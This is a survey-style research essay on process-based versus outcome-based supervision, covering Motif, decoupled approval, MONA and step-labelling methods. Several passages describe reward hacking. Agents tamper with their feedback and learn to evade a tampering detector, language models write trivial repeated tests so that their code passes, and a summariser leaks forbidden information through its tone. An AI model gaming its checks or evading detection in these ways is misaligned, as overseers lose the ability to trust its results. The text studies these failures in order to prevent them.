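Agents trained on preferences averaged 89.9 across the domains, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The robot scores in the first average relied on preferences from a version of PaliGemma that the researchers had fine-tuned on captioned images of the task. Agents trained on the original PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time on one robot task.

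The researchers also let GPT-4o choose the actions itself. It did about as well as the trained agents on the web tasks but badly on the others. To find out why, they gave a language model two consecutive observations and asked which of two actions had led from one to the other. They also gave it an observation and an action and asked which of two observations came next. It did relatively poorly on both tests. A model can apparently rate situations usefully without understanding very well how actions produce them.

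### Where the label came from

In a passage on credit assignment, Klissarov and colleagues explain that they sampled observations at random from within trajectories to get the language model's preferences on any observation instead of only on final states. They describe this as "a distinction also known as process-based and outcome-based reward models", and cite the two mathematics experiments.

They give no further argument for the label. They base their distinction only on where in the trajectory the judge looks, not on what the judge is asked or whether it judges a step or a situation.

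An even simpler version of this view is common in work on language models. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposed roadmap for reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, defines a process reward as one that provides a signal for intermediate steps as well as the last. An outcome reward is a special case in which every intermediate reward is zero. For a correct four-step solution, the outcome rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, while process rewards may have other values in the first three places. On this definition, the two differ only in granularity, meaning how finely the reward divides up the trajectory.

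### Credit at the key and the door

Klissarov and colleagues were interested in granularity because it helps with credit assignment. They demonstrated this in a small grid world, where an agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal. The ordinary reward is 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. The preference-derived reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the ordinary reward.

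In three domains, they also trained an agent and measured how well the preference-derived reward correlated with the agent's value function at different stages of training. The correlation rose as the agent improved. For Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player by hand, estimated its value function from many games, and found that the reward correlated almost perfectly with it.

So the language model's preferences seem to track how promising a situation would be for a competent player rather than for the agent currently in training. Monte Carlo step labels instead estimate the chances of success for whichever model completes the solutions.

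An appendix explains why such a score should speed up learning, using earlier theory on heuristics in reinforcement learning. Let h(s) be a guess at how good state s is. Instead of the original reward r and discount factor γ, the agent trains with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 nothing changes. At λ = 0 the new discount factor is 0, so the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that.

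Suppose the goal in the grid world is still far away, so r is 0, and γ is 0.9. If picking up the key leads to a state with h = 0.6 and wandering off leads to one with h = 0.4, then at λ = 0 the two actions earn 0.54 and 0.36, and the agent can learn to take the key without ever having reached the goal. If h equals the value function of the best possible policy, the agent can still learn to act optimally this way. Errors in h can mislead the agent, and the theory bounds the resulting loss in performance by the largest gap between h and that value function. The main experiments used the preference-derived score as the reward instead of applying this formula, so the theory supports them only loosely.

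### Preferences gathered too early or from too little

In NetHack, the preference-derived reward still relied on the repeat count. Such counts are hard to use in many other environments, such as those where the agent sees camera images and rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried replacing the count with an instruction. They showed Llama pairs of short sequences instead of pairs of single observations, and told it to avoid choosing sequences with repetitions. The agent performed about as well as it had with the count.

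This worked only when preferences were gathered during training and the reward model scored more than one observation at a time. Gathering all the preferences before training made performance collapse, probably because the policy kept changing during training. The theory supports this explanation, since h becomes outdated unless it is updated on situations that the current policy reaches. Performance was equally poor when the reward model scored one observation at a time. A single screen does not show whether the agent has just spent fifty turns walking in circles.

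Motif worked with single messages and preferences gathered in advance. The repeat count seems to have supplied some of the history the judge lacked.

The judge also needs information about the rules. In a variant of Wordle with an altered colour code, Llama's preferences correlated very poorly with the value function of a near-optimal player until the researchers added hints about the new code to the prompt.

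### Later versions

Motif needs a large set of observations before training can begin, and the researchers collected theirs from an agent trained on the game score, which is awkward for a method meant for tasks without a good reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to collect observations in advance. Its system, ONI, sends messages to a language model while the agent plays and updates the reward as the answers come in. Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps of play, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps.

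They compared three kinds of reward. For the simplest, a language model labels messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress, the labels are stored, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a message labelled helpful comes up again. The second trains a classifier on the same labels, so it can also score messages the language model has not labelled. The third fits a reward model to preferences between pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three keep the repeat count.

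The classifier matched Motif on every task except the oracle task. That exception is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept the version of the task that an agent can pass by hallucinating. They suspect that preferences did no better than the classifier because their tasks take place early in the game, where the agent sees only a small share of the possible messages, and that finer distinctions would matter more if the messages were more varied.

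Their results also suggest that some of the benefit on these tasks comes from fairly crude information. They built a reward from the similarity between the words in a message and the words in a description of the goal. Combined with the repeat count, this reward performed nearly as well as Motif and ONI, but without the count it failed completely. It also produced nearly identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the opposite instruction, whereas the language model's labels produced different agents.

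Other successors changed the judge's input. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate preference-derived reward for each of five skills, such as exploring a level or trading with shopkeepers, and had a language model write code to switch between them. Messages alone gave the judge too little context for such specific preferences, so the researchers added the player's dungeon level, experience level, and how the state had changed over the last 100 steps. The combined agent reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 46% of attempts and the Oracle's level in 29%, without training on either task. Motif agents with a single reward, trained separately for each task, reached them in 9% and 2%.

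*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a robotics method that compares short sequences, using the first, middle and last image of each. The method trains the policy directly on the resulting preferences, without fitting a reward model. It uses sequences because, according to the paper, a single image does not represent the agent's behaviour accurately enough.

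The judge's knowledge of the task mattered a great deal. In NetHack, Motif performed well even with a prompt that did not mention the goal, presumably because Llama 2 already had knowledge of the game. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) had a language model compare trajectories without being told the task, which it could not infer. The fitted reward model predicted 50.2% of held-out preferences, no better than guessing. When the researchers inspected the pairs, they found that the language model's choices were based on a task it had made up. The resulting reward still covered every intermediate state but contained no useful information.

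### The case for the label

Uesato and colleagues meant their distinction to cover any sequence of actions. A NetHack trajectory is such a sequence, so there must be some process-based way to supervise it.

Preferences between observations could plausibly count as process supervision because the judge isn't shown how the trajectory ended. In Motif, Llama is given a message from the middle of a game but not the game's outcome, so its judgement can't simply restate the result. If process supervision means feedback based on examining the work rather than checking the answer, Motif fits the term better than Monte Carlo reward models do.

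The rewards also show where in a long trajectory something useful happened, which is what people want from step feedback. In robotics, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) uses "process reward" in this sense, for a dense signal of progress. It points out that Monte Carlo estimates are impractical for robots, because nobody can put a physical robot back into the same state hundreds of times. A judge that uses only observations doesn't need these resets.

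Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback mostly where it does not. NetHack's score is unreliable, as the agent that killed its pet for points shows. Uesato and colleagues also expected process feedback to favour steps that people understand. A sentence in plain English was enough to change the priorities of Motif's agents, which also behaved more like human players than agents trained on the score did.

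### Progress and correctness

Defining process supervision by granularity alone makes the category far too wide. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on agents that learn reusable skills, describes a common novelty bonus that gives an agent a reward of N(s)^(−1/2) for visiting state s, where N(s) is the number of visits so far. The reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.71 for the second, and 0.5 for the fourth. This bonus rewards every intermediate state without anyone judging the agent's steps. The NetHack score also provides rewards throughout the game. Under the definition in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, both would be process rewards.

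Klissarov and colleagues' version avoids this because it requires a judge who looks at intermediate situations. But it doesn't restrict what the judge is asked, and the questions vary widely. The table compares the instructions that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators with the questions in Motif, ONI, the 2024 robot experiments, and *SENSEI* (2025), which applies Motif's method to images before the agent has any task.

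| What the judge sees | Question |
|---|---|
| A written solution | Where is the first major mistake? |
| Two NetHack messages | Which is more likely to mean progress towards the goal? |
| One NetHack message | Is this helpful for making progress? |
| Images of a robot arm | Does the image satisfy the task? |
| Two images, no task | Which is more interesting? |

All of these questions produce feedback on intermediate steps or states, but only the first is about mistakes. The robot question is whether the task is done, which is a question about the outcome, repeated at every moment. The last question is unrelated to how well a task is done.

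The main doubt about calling these scores process supervision is that they measure progress, while the mathematics experiments were about correctness. ONI shows that this difference has little to do with the form of the data. Its classifier learns from labels of 1 or 0 on intermediate observations, much as a process reward model learns from labels on the lines of a solution. But the language model is prompted to treat "That door is closed" as neutral and give it the same label as an unhelpful message, whereas a neutral step counted as good in the main results from OpenAI's experiment.

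The hallucinating agent shows why the difference can matter. Someone who watched a whole run and judged whether each action was a legitimate way of looking for the Oracle would probably have objected when the agent ate the mold to hallucinate. Motif's reward could not reflect this objection. Messages about killing monsters received some of the highest rewards, and no message could receive less than zero.

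The doubt gives less reason to call other rewards process supervision but not these. A strict test of correctness would exclude both Motif and Monte Carlo reward models. A weaker test might require only that the judge assess the agent's actions for either correctness or usefulness. Motif could still fail that test, because its judge compared messages without any record of what the agent had done.

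## The view that process supervision must not depend on results

Another view of process supervision focuses on where the feedback comes from. On this view, it matters less whether the judge scores a step or a situation than whether the results of the policy's actions can influence the score. This supports counting Motif as process supervision, because Llama judged messages without information about how the game ended. People who hold this view are mostly concerned with safety, since a policy that isn't rewarded for its measured results has less incentive to manipulate the measurement.

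### Ought's spectrum

In April 2022, seven months before the first mathematics experiment, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought described a spectrum of ways to build AI systems. At the outcome-based end, one overall measure of success shapes every part of the system. Their example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has separate networks for representing a position, predicting the next one, and choosing a move. Training adjusts all of them together to maximise reward, so the prediction network need not contain a model of the game that a person could understand.

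At the process-based end, people trust a system because they understand why each part should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it well, not because of the track record of similar telescopes. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, and nobody can check the answer afterwards.

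Most systems fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagine an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from the company's returns and comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. An intermediate version uses foresight to find several good options, then uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among them.

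They prefer the process-based end for two reasons. The first is that results are often unavailable. Nobody can train a forecaster on the effects a policy will have in thirty years, whereas data on what keeps people watching videos arrives within minutes. If AI can learn only from results, it will improve faster at holding people's attention than at long-term planning.

The second is that a capable system will eventually game the measure of results. Any such measure is a proxy that cannot fully distinguish things that are good from things that seem good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a sufficiently strong optimiser will do that.

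Ought's remedy requires more than feedback on steps. The designer has to break a long task into short subtasks that make sense by themselves, then collect demonstrations and feedback for each. Even then, Stuhlmüller and Byun regard every neural network as outcome-based to some extent, because training selects whatever internal weights make the whole network perform well. By that standard, a large model that writes mathematics while people mark each line is only partly process-based.

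They also expected developers to drift away from process-based systems, since training a whole system on one metric will almost always improve that metric. They hoped such a system could resist this drift by having one part reject any change that made the other parts harder to understand. Commenting on Ought's forum version of the argument, a reader asked why anyone under pressure to improve results would install such a rule. Another replied that systems trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which their owners would want to avoid anyway. This gives owners a reason to care about process, but they would still be under pressure to improve results.

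### The tampering argument

Uesato and colleagues (2022) made the worry about gaming more specific. An assistant that learns to maximise its users' total satisfaction could nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action individually, the assistant may still change what they want. But the change comes too late to raise the rating of the action that caused it, so training does not reinforce that action for its influence.

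The argument also requires that each action be reinforced only according to its own rating. Suppose an assistant can give honest advice, which earns a rating of 0.6, or flattering advice, which earns 0.5 but makes the user easier to please. The next nine ratings average 0.7 after honest advice and 0.9 after flattery. Honest advice earns the higher immediate rating, but flattery earns the higher total over all ten ratings, 8.6 to 6.9. Rating each action separately therefore achieves little if training adds up the ratings. Using only an action's own rating corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0 in reinforcement learning, and researchers call this *myopic optimisation*.

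One alternative is to keep the measure of results and add a penalty whenever someone notices tampering. Uesato and colleagues point out that this works only if people can detect the tampering. Subtle shifts in users' preferences would be hard to measure, and decisions that look harmless can add up.

The source of the rating also matters, because someone who rates a step may be judging it only by how it turned out. A manager who scores each of the business adviser's decisions after reading the annual accounts gives detailed feedback, but it is still feedback on results. Monte Carlo step labels go further, because each score is simply a success rate. On this view, feedback can cover every step and still be outcome-based.

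### Decoupled approval

Some of the same researchers had already worked out the tampering argument formally. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own feedback. The agents learn from *approval*, δ(s, a), which is how much a supervisor likes action a in state s, considering its long-term consequences. Because approval already reflects those consequences, the agent can maximise it one step at a time.

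A myopic agent can still tamper if an action corrupts the rating of that same action. For example, if pressing a button adds points to the next rating, the agent gets those points for the press itself, however much the supervisor dislikes it.

Decoupled approval breaks that link. In each state, the policy samples two actions independently. The agent carries out one, a, and the supervisor rates the other, k. Training then changes the probability of k according to the rating. Pressing the button still inflates the rating, but that rating applies to k, which the policy chose independently of the press.

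The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount c to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. Under that assumption, the two methods maximise different quantities:

Ordinary approval: δ(s, a) + E[c(s′) | s, a]

Decoupled approval: δ(s, k)

Here s′ is the state after the agent acts. Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button, and pressing adds 5 to the approval the agent receives. With ordinary approval, the agent receives 1 for working and 5 for pressing. With decoupled approval and a policy that presses the button 20% of the time, tampering adds 1 on average, whichever action the supervisor is asked about. Approval then averages 2 when the question is about working and 1 when it is about pressing, so working still receives 1 more than pressing, as it would without tampering.

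The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
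| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent whose rewards bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from myopia. The agent with myopic approval did not look for the blocks, but it would throw one if it came across it on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, bringing the rate down to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

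The penalty for detected tampering failed because an agent could learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The assumption about tampering is strong. It rules out an agent that persuades its supervisor to like one particular kind of action, which is how one would expect manipulation of people to work. The supervisor in the experiment was also close to ideal, because it was a network that had learned from the true rewards. It had therefore learned from past results, though it didn't see the results of the action it was rating. Uesato and colleagues later called such methods "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", so they evidently count feedback as process-based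 if the supervisor doesn't see the results of the action it is rating, even if it has learned from earlier results.

### MONA

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler method, *MONA*, and tested it on language models. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, meaning approval from an overseer who thinks ahead. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

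They target *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy where at least two steps are each necessary but not sufficient alone. An example is blocking a camera and then stealing something. Telling users what they want to hear doesn't count, because it takes only one step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action a that maximises, respectively:

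Ordinary: r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

MONA: r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

V(s′) is the value function from the first section, which is estimated during training from the rewards that follow. MONA replaces it with r_A, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. r_I is the immediate reward for the action. Both agents can learn to prepare for the future, but the MONA agent learns only preparation that the overseer expects to help, whereas the ordinary agent learns any preparation that leads to more reward.

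Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. For an ordinary agent, such chains run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they stop at the current step, so it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the current approval.

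The agent can still exploit the current approval by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training encourages, so an agent might still find a multi-step hack by luck if each step happens to look good to the overseer.

### What the overseer may use

For any of this to work, approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues say that this excludes several methods of generating step labels automatically, among them Monte Carlo labels. The overseer may use a fixed rule, human ratings, a language model with written principles, or months of research, so long as the judgement is a prediction. They arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

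1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders may correctly foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and never mention that it is a hack.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward. The agent can then gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack.
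5. An AI finishes the task in a simulator, which protects only against hacks that the simulator cannot represent.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer works backwards from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

The rule is not absolute. In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Shah said that he would probably let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen immediately after each action. He thought this was safe and would prevent silly mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link. The immediate reward can also be a measured result. In the experiment described next, it came from running the model's code.

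### Hacks in spite of step rewards

In the test-writing experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote code, which was scored by the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

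Farquhar and colleagues trained models on 649 problems using ordinary training and MONA, with the same rewards for both and ten runs of each. The only difference was that only ordinary training also counted the reward for the code towards the step that wrote the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models were reward hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, one wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back in order. Its code returned the input unchanged and passed. On the same problem, the MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary models ended up repeating one test and returning a constant. They finished with the higher measured reward, but the MONA models did better on thorough tests that neither group had seen.

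So rewarding each step did not prevent a multi-step hack, even though the judge of the tests looked only at the tests. As a made-up example, suppose that thorough and trivial tests are equally correct and earn 0.1 each, and that the model's code passes 70% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the share of tests passed to the reward for writing them, so it compares 0.8 with 1.1 and reinforces the trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for writing the tests, which are both 0.1, so it does not favor the trivial ones.

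The second comparison is a tie, so in this example MONA gives the model no reason to favor either trivial or thorough tests. Whether it writes thorough ones depends on its existing habits, unless the overseer starts to reward coverage. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it explored.

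A further experiment, on decisions about loan applications, had the same pattern: ordinary training produced a two-step hack and MONA did not.

### The blocked camera

The remaining experiment used longer sequences of up to 50 moves. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the designers expect one box per episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first as well.

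*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. MONA therefore does more than keep agents from discovering hacks.

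The researchers also varied the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. With a longer horizon, the agent hacked more often. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it mostly did what they intended at some horizon. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

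These agents had an unusually good overseer, since the approval came from the value function of a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. Heath replaced this overseer with two learned classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as approval. The best such agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, which seems right. Because the agent rarely completed the task, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

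### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test the rule about consequences. The model first summarises an application, leaving out a piece of information it is not supposed to use, then decides from the summary alone. In this test, they based approval of a summary on how well a frozen copy of the model scored when it made the decision. Training was still myopic, so the model could not benefit from its own later actions.

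The hack returned when the model learned to write summaries whose tone hinted at the forbidden information, and the frozen copy used the hints to score well. Myopic optimisation didn't prevent this because it only stopped the model from cooperating with its own later steps, and the model could cooperate with the copy just as well.

Step-level feedback can therefore fail if the training horizon is long or if approval depends on results. When a reader asked whether MONA just means using process-based feedback, Shah answered that it also means not passing rewards backwards in time, and that this was the paper's main focus.

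This makes the view harder to apply than the others, because nobody can tell from a reward model alone whether it will meet both conditions in use. The same scores could train one policy myopically and another with a long horizon. Researchers also use the term "process supervision" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for step-level rewards in general, as in the mathematics papers, and list it among the methods that can still lead to reward hacking. Others had been using it for the full approach that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA.

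### Good strategies that nobody foresaw

The drawback is that a policy cannot learn a strategy from its success if the overseer doesn't see why the strategy is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent would probably never have learned that move.

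They reply that the reward in Go is perfect, since winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is imperfect, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well could be a brilliant idea or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Giving up the brilliant ideas to avoid the hacks can be sensible if the hacks are dangerous enough. They did not think the hacks of early 2025 systems were that dangerous, so they recommended better monitoring instead.

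The loss is also smaller than it may seem, because an overseer only has to recognise a good action, which is usually easier than thinking of one, and the agent can explain its proposal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals an expert's value function, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best next action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. They assume that somebody can supply such a function, which is by far the hardest part.

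### Hacks in a single step

MONA does not prevent actions that deceive the overseer immediately. In the test-writing task, some models wrote code with a long list of special cases, one for each test. The length penalty happened to remove the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single actions are easier to evaluate and do less damage than long plans, so the designer should make steps small enough to judge accurately. They admit that nobody knows how small the steps would need to be for a very capable system.

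One commenter on the blog post asked whether an agent trained this way would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah thought this unlikely for agents of modest ability. An overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but would then approve going back and would be unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Another commenter said it is probably easier to fool someone about the result of several weeks' work than about one step of it. That seems a fair reply if the alternative is outcome-based training, but it doesn't show that judging steps is good enough.

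### Byrnes's doubts

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023), predates the paper. It examines a version of the idea that Byrnes had discussed at length with Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes later noted that this idea is also called MONA, and Shah confirmed that the two are the same.

In Byrnes's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI alternates between thinking and printing a proposed step. A supervisor sometimes audits a proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts the AI according to the audit. The attraction seems to be that people can read the process. Byrnes objected that every printed step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, and that this made the label "process-based" almost "a shell game".

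After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he concluded that the proposal is safer because it keeps the AI away from the internet and from people while it thinks, and never reinforces it for what happens once someone carries out a step. He did not think the readable steps made it safer, so the AI could think for five hours in a way that no human could follow and the proposal would be no worse. He reads Ought's version as different because it relies on limiting how much hidden thinking takes place.

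Byrnes accepts that the method solves its intended problem. Without it, an AI might do slightly better at its task by quietly acquiring some money or influence, training would reinforce this, and the habit would grow. But he thinks an AI could develop long-term goals anyway. Predicting what an auditor will approve is easier for an AI that anticipates what will happen, and an AI that cares about the future may score just as well in audits as one that cares only about the audit. Training would not correct this until the two motives led to different actions, which might be too late. Karnofsky considers that danger noticeably less likely than the one the method removes. Farquhar and colleagues say their training gives no incentive for it, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen.

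Byrnes considers this drawback more serious. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the project can't distinguish it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. The AI has no stake in the project's success, so it will propose whatever looks best in the audit. Requests for information are especially hard to audit. If the AI says it needs to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor can't check whether it really is unsure. Byrnes suspects that such an AI might be unable to do anything significant. However, he is discussing systems that learn much as a brain does, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

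The MONA experiments don't settle this. The judge in the test-writing task had to read only one short problem and ten tests, and the approval on the grid came from a policy that already knew the solution. Adding random noise to that approval does not imitate an auditor who lacks context, because such an auditor will keep making the same kinds of mistakes. Shah's overseer can read the history of the run, which should help when the task is booking a restaurant. For the aeroplane, understanding the history could take nearly as much work as the design.

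## The view that step rewards and final rewards carry the same information

Many process reward models are trained on step scores that researchers compute from data on final results. This costs far less than paying people to read the steps. If the conversion loses nothing, step rewards and final rewards carry the same information in two formats, and it matters little which of them a given kind of AI feedback resembles.

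### Step labels from sampled completions

The prevailing method produces Monte Carlo step labels. The label for step t is the share of k completions from that step that reach the right answer:

c_t = (completions from step t with the right answer) / k

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) applies this to every step and counts a step as good if at least one completion succeeds. Training against the resulting reward model raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1%.

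Completing every solution from every step takes a lot of computing. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the cost by searching only for the first error:

1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and complete it eight times from its midpoint.
2. If any completion succeeds, treat the first half as sound and look for the error in the second half. If none succeeds, look in the first half.
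3. Halve that part again, and continue until a single step is left.

For a solution of 16 steps, this takes four rounds and 32 completions instead of 128. The researchers also keep the completions in a tree and start new searches from them. They favour completions that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computing budget, they collected 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by completing from every step. They trained on 1.5 million of the labels.

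Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, mostly because of voting. Taking the most common of 64 answers gives 67.2% without any reward model, and weighting the votes with the reward model adds 2.2 points. Weighting them instead with a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K gives 67.6%.

The search assumes that a false step never leads to a right answer and that a sound step always can. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors in both directions. Two lines from an earlier table show how common these errors can be when a line passes if at least one of eight completions is correct. After the false line "3 × 4 = 14" in the pens problem, the model has a 0.2 chance of finishing correctly, so the line passes 83% of the time. After the sound first line of the harder proof, the chance is 0.1, so the line passes only 57% of the time.

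On a small test set of steps, a reward model trained on the fraction c_t classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on yes-or-no labels. But even with unlimited completions, the false line would still get a higher fraction than the true one.

### Implicit step rewards

Another method needs no completions. Researchers fine-tune a copy of a language model on final results, or on preferences between whole trajectories, so that good trajectories become more probable than they were for the original model. Comparing the two models then gives a reward for the whole trajectory:

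R(τ) = β log( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) )

Here π is the fine-tuned model, π_ref is the original, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models on preferences, puts this R into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to fit the judges' choices. The probability of a trajectory's actions is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

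R(τ) = Σ_t β log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

Each term can serve as the reward for one step. With β = 1, a step whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.69, and a step whose probability fell by half gets −0.69. ImplicitPRM, a method from 2024, learns these step rewards from labels that mark whole solutions right or wrong. PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards) uses such rewards to train a policy. The same formula applies to an agent if each a_t is an action and the judge compares complete runs.

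A label on a whole solution constrains only the sum of the step rewards, so how that sum divides among the steps depends on how the network generalises from one solution to another. This works much less well than the algebra suggests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution as correct scores zero. A reward model from the PRIME project scored 34.5. ImplicitPRM scored 41.5 after training on 197,000 solutions and 26.7 after training on 3,200.

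### A judge that learns from verdicts on answers

Fan and colleagues got far better step labels from the same kind of data by having the reward model write out its reasoning. Their method, TIPS, works as follows:

1. The model reads a problem and a solution, and thinks through the solution in writing.
2. It labels every step 1 or 0, then labels the final answer 1 or 0.
3. A program checks only the label on the final answer. The whole judgement earns 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
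4. The researchers sample several judgements of the same solution and subtract their average reward. Training then reinforces every word of a judgement in proportion to the difference, including the step labels that nobody checked.

If six of eight judgements get the final answer's label right, those six each receive +0.25 and the other two each receive −0.75.

With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct, which was only prompted to judge the solutions, scored 79.4, and o1-mini scored 87.9. Two annotators read 60 judgements by a slightly weaker TIPS model. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 it had also explained the error correctly.

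The explanation is that checking steps is a good way to find out whether an answer is right, so judgements with careful checking earn more reward. Uesato and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in 2022, when their ORM's scores came to resemble human step labels. Fan and colleagues make the argument precise with a bound from information theory. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the written reasoning, X what the model can tell before it starts writing, and e its error rate on final answers. Then

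I(Z; Y | X) ≥ H(D | X) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, X)

The left side measures, in bits, how much the written reasoning reveals about the step labels. H(D | X) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, H_b(e) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability e, and H(D | Y, X) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the model knew every step label.

Suppose the answer is initially a coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained model is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits from the bound. If the step labels determine whether the answer is right, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. If knowing the step labels would still leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about them.

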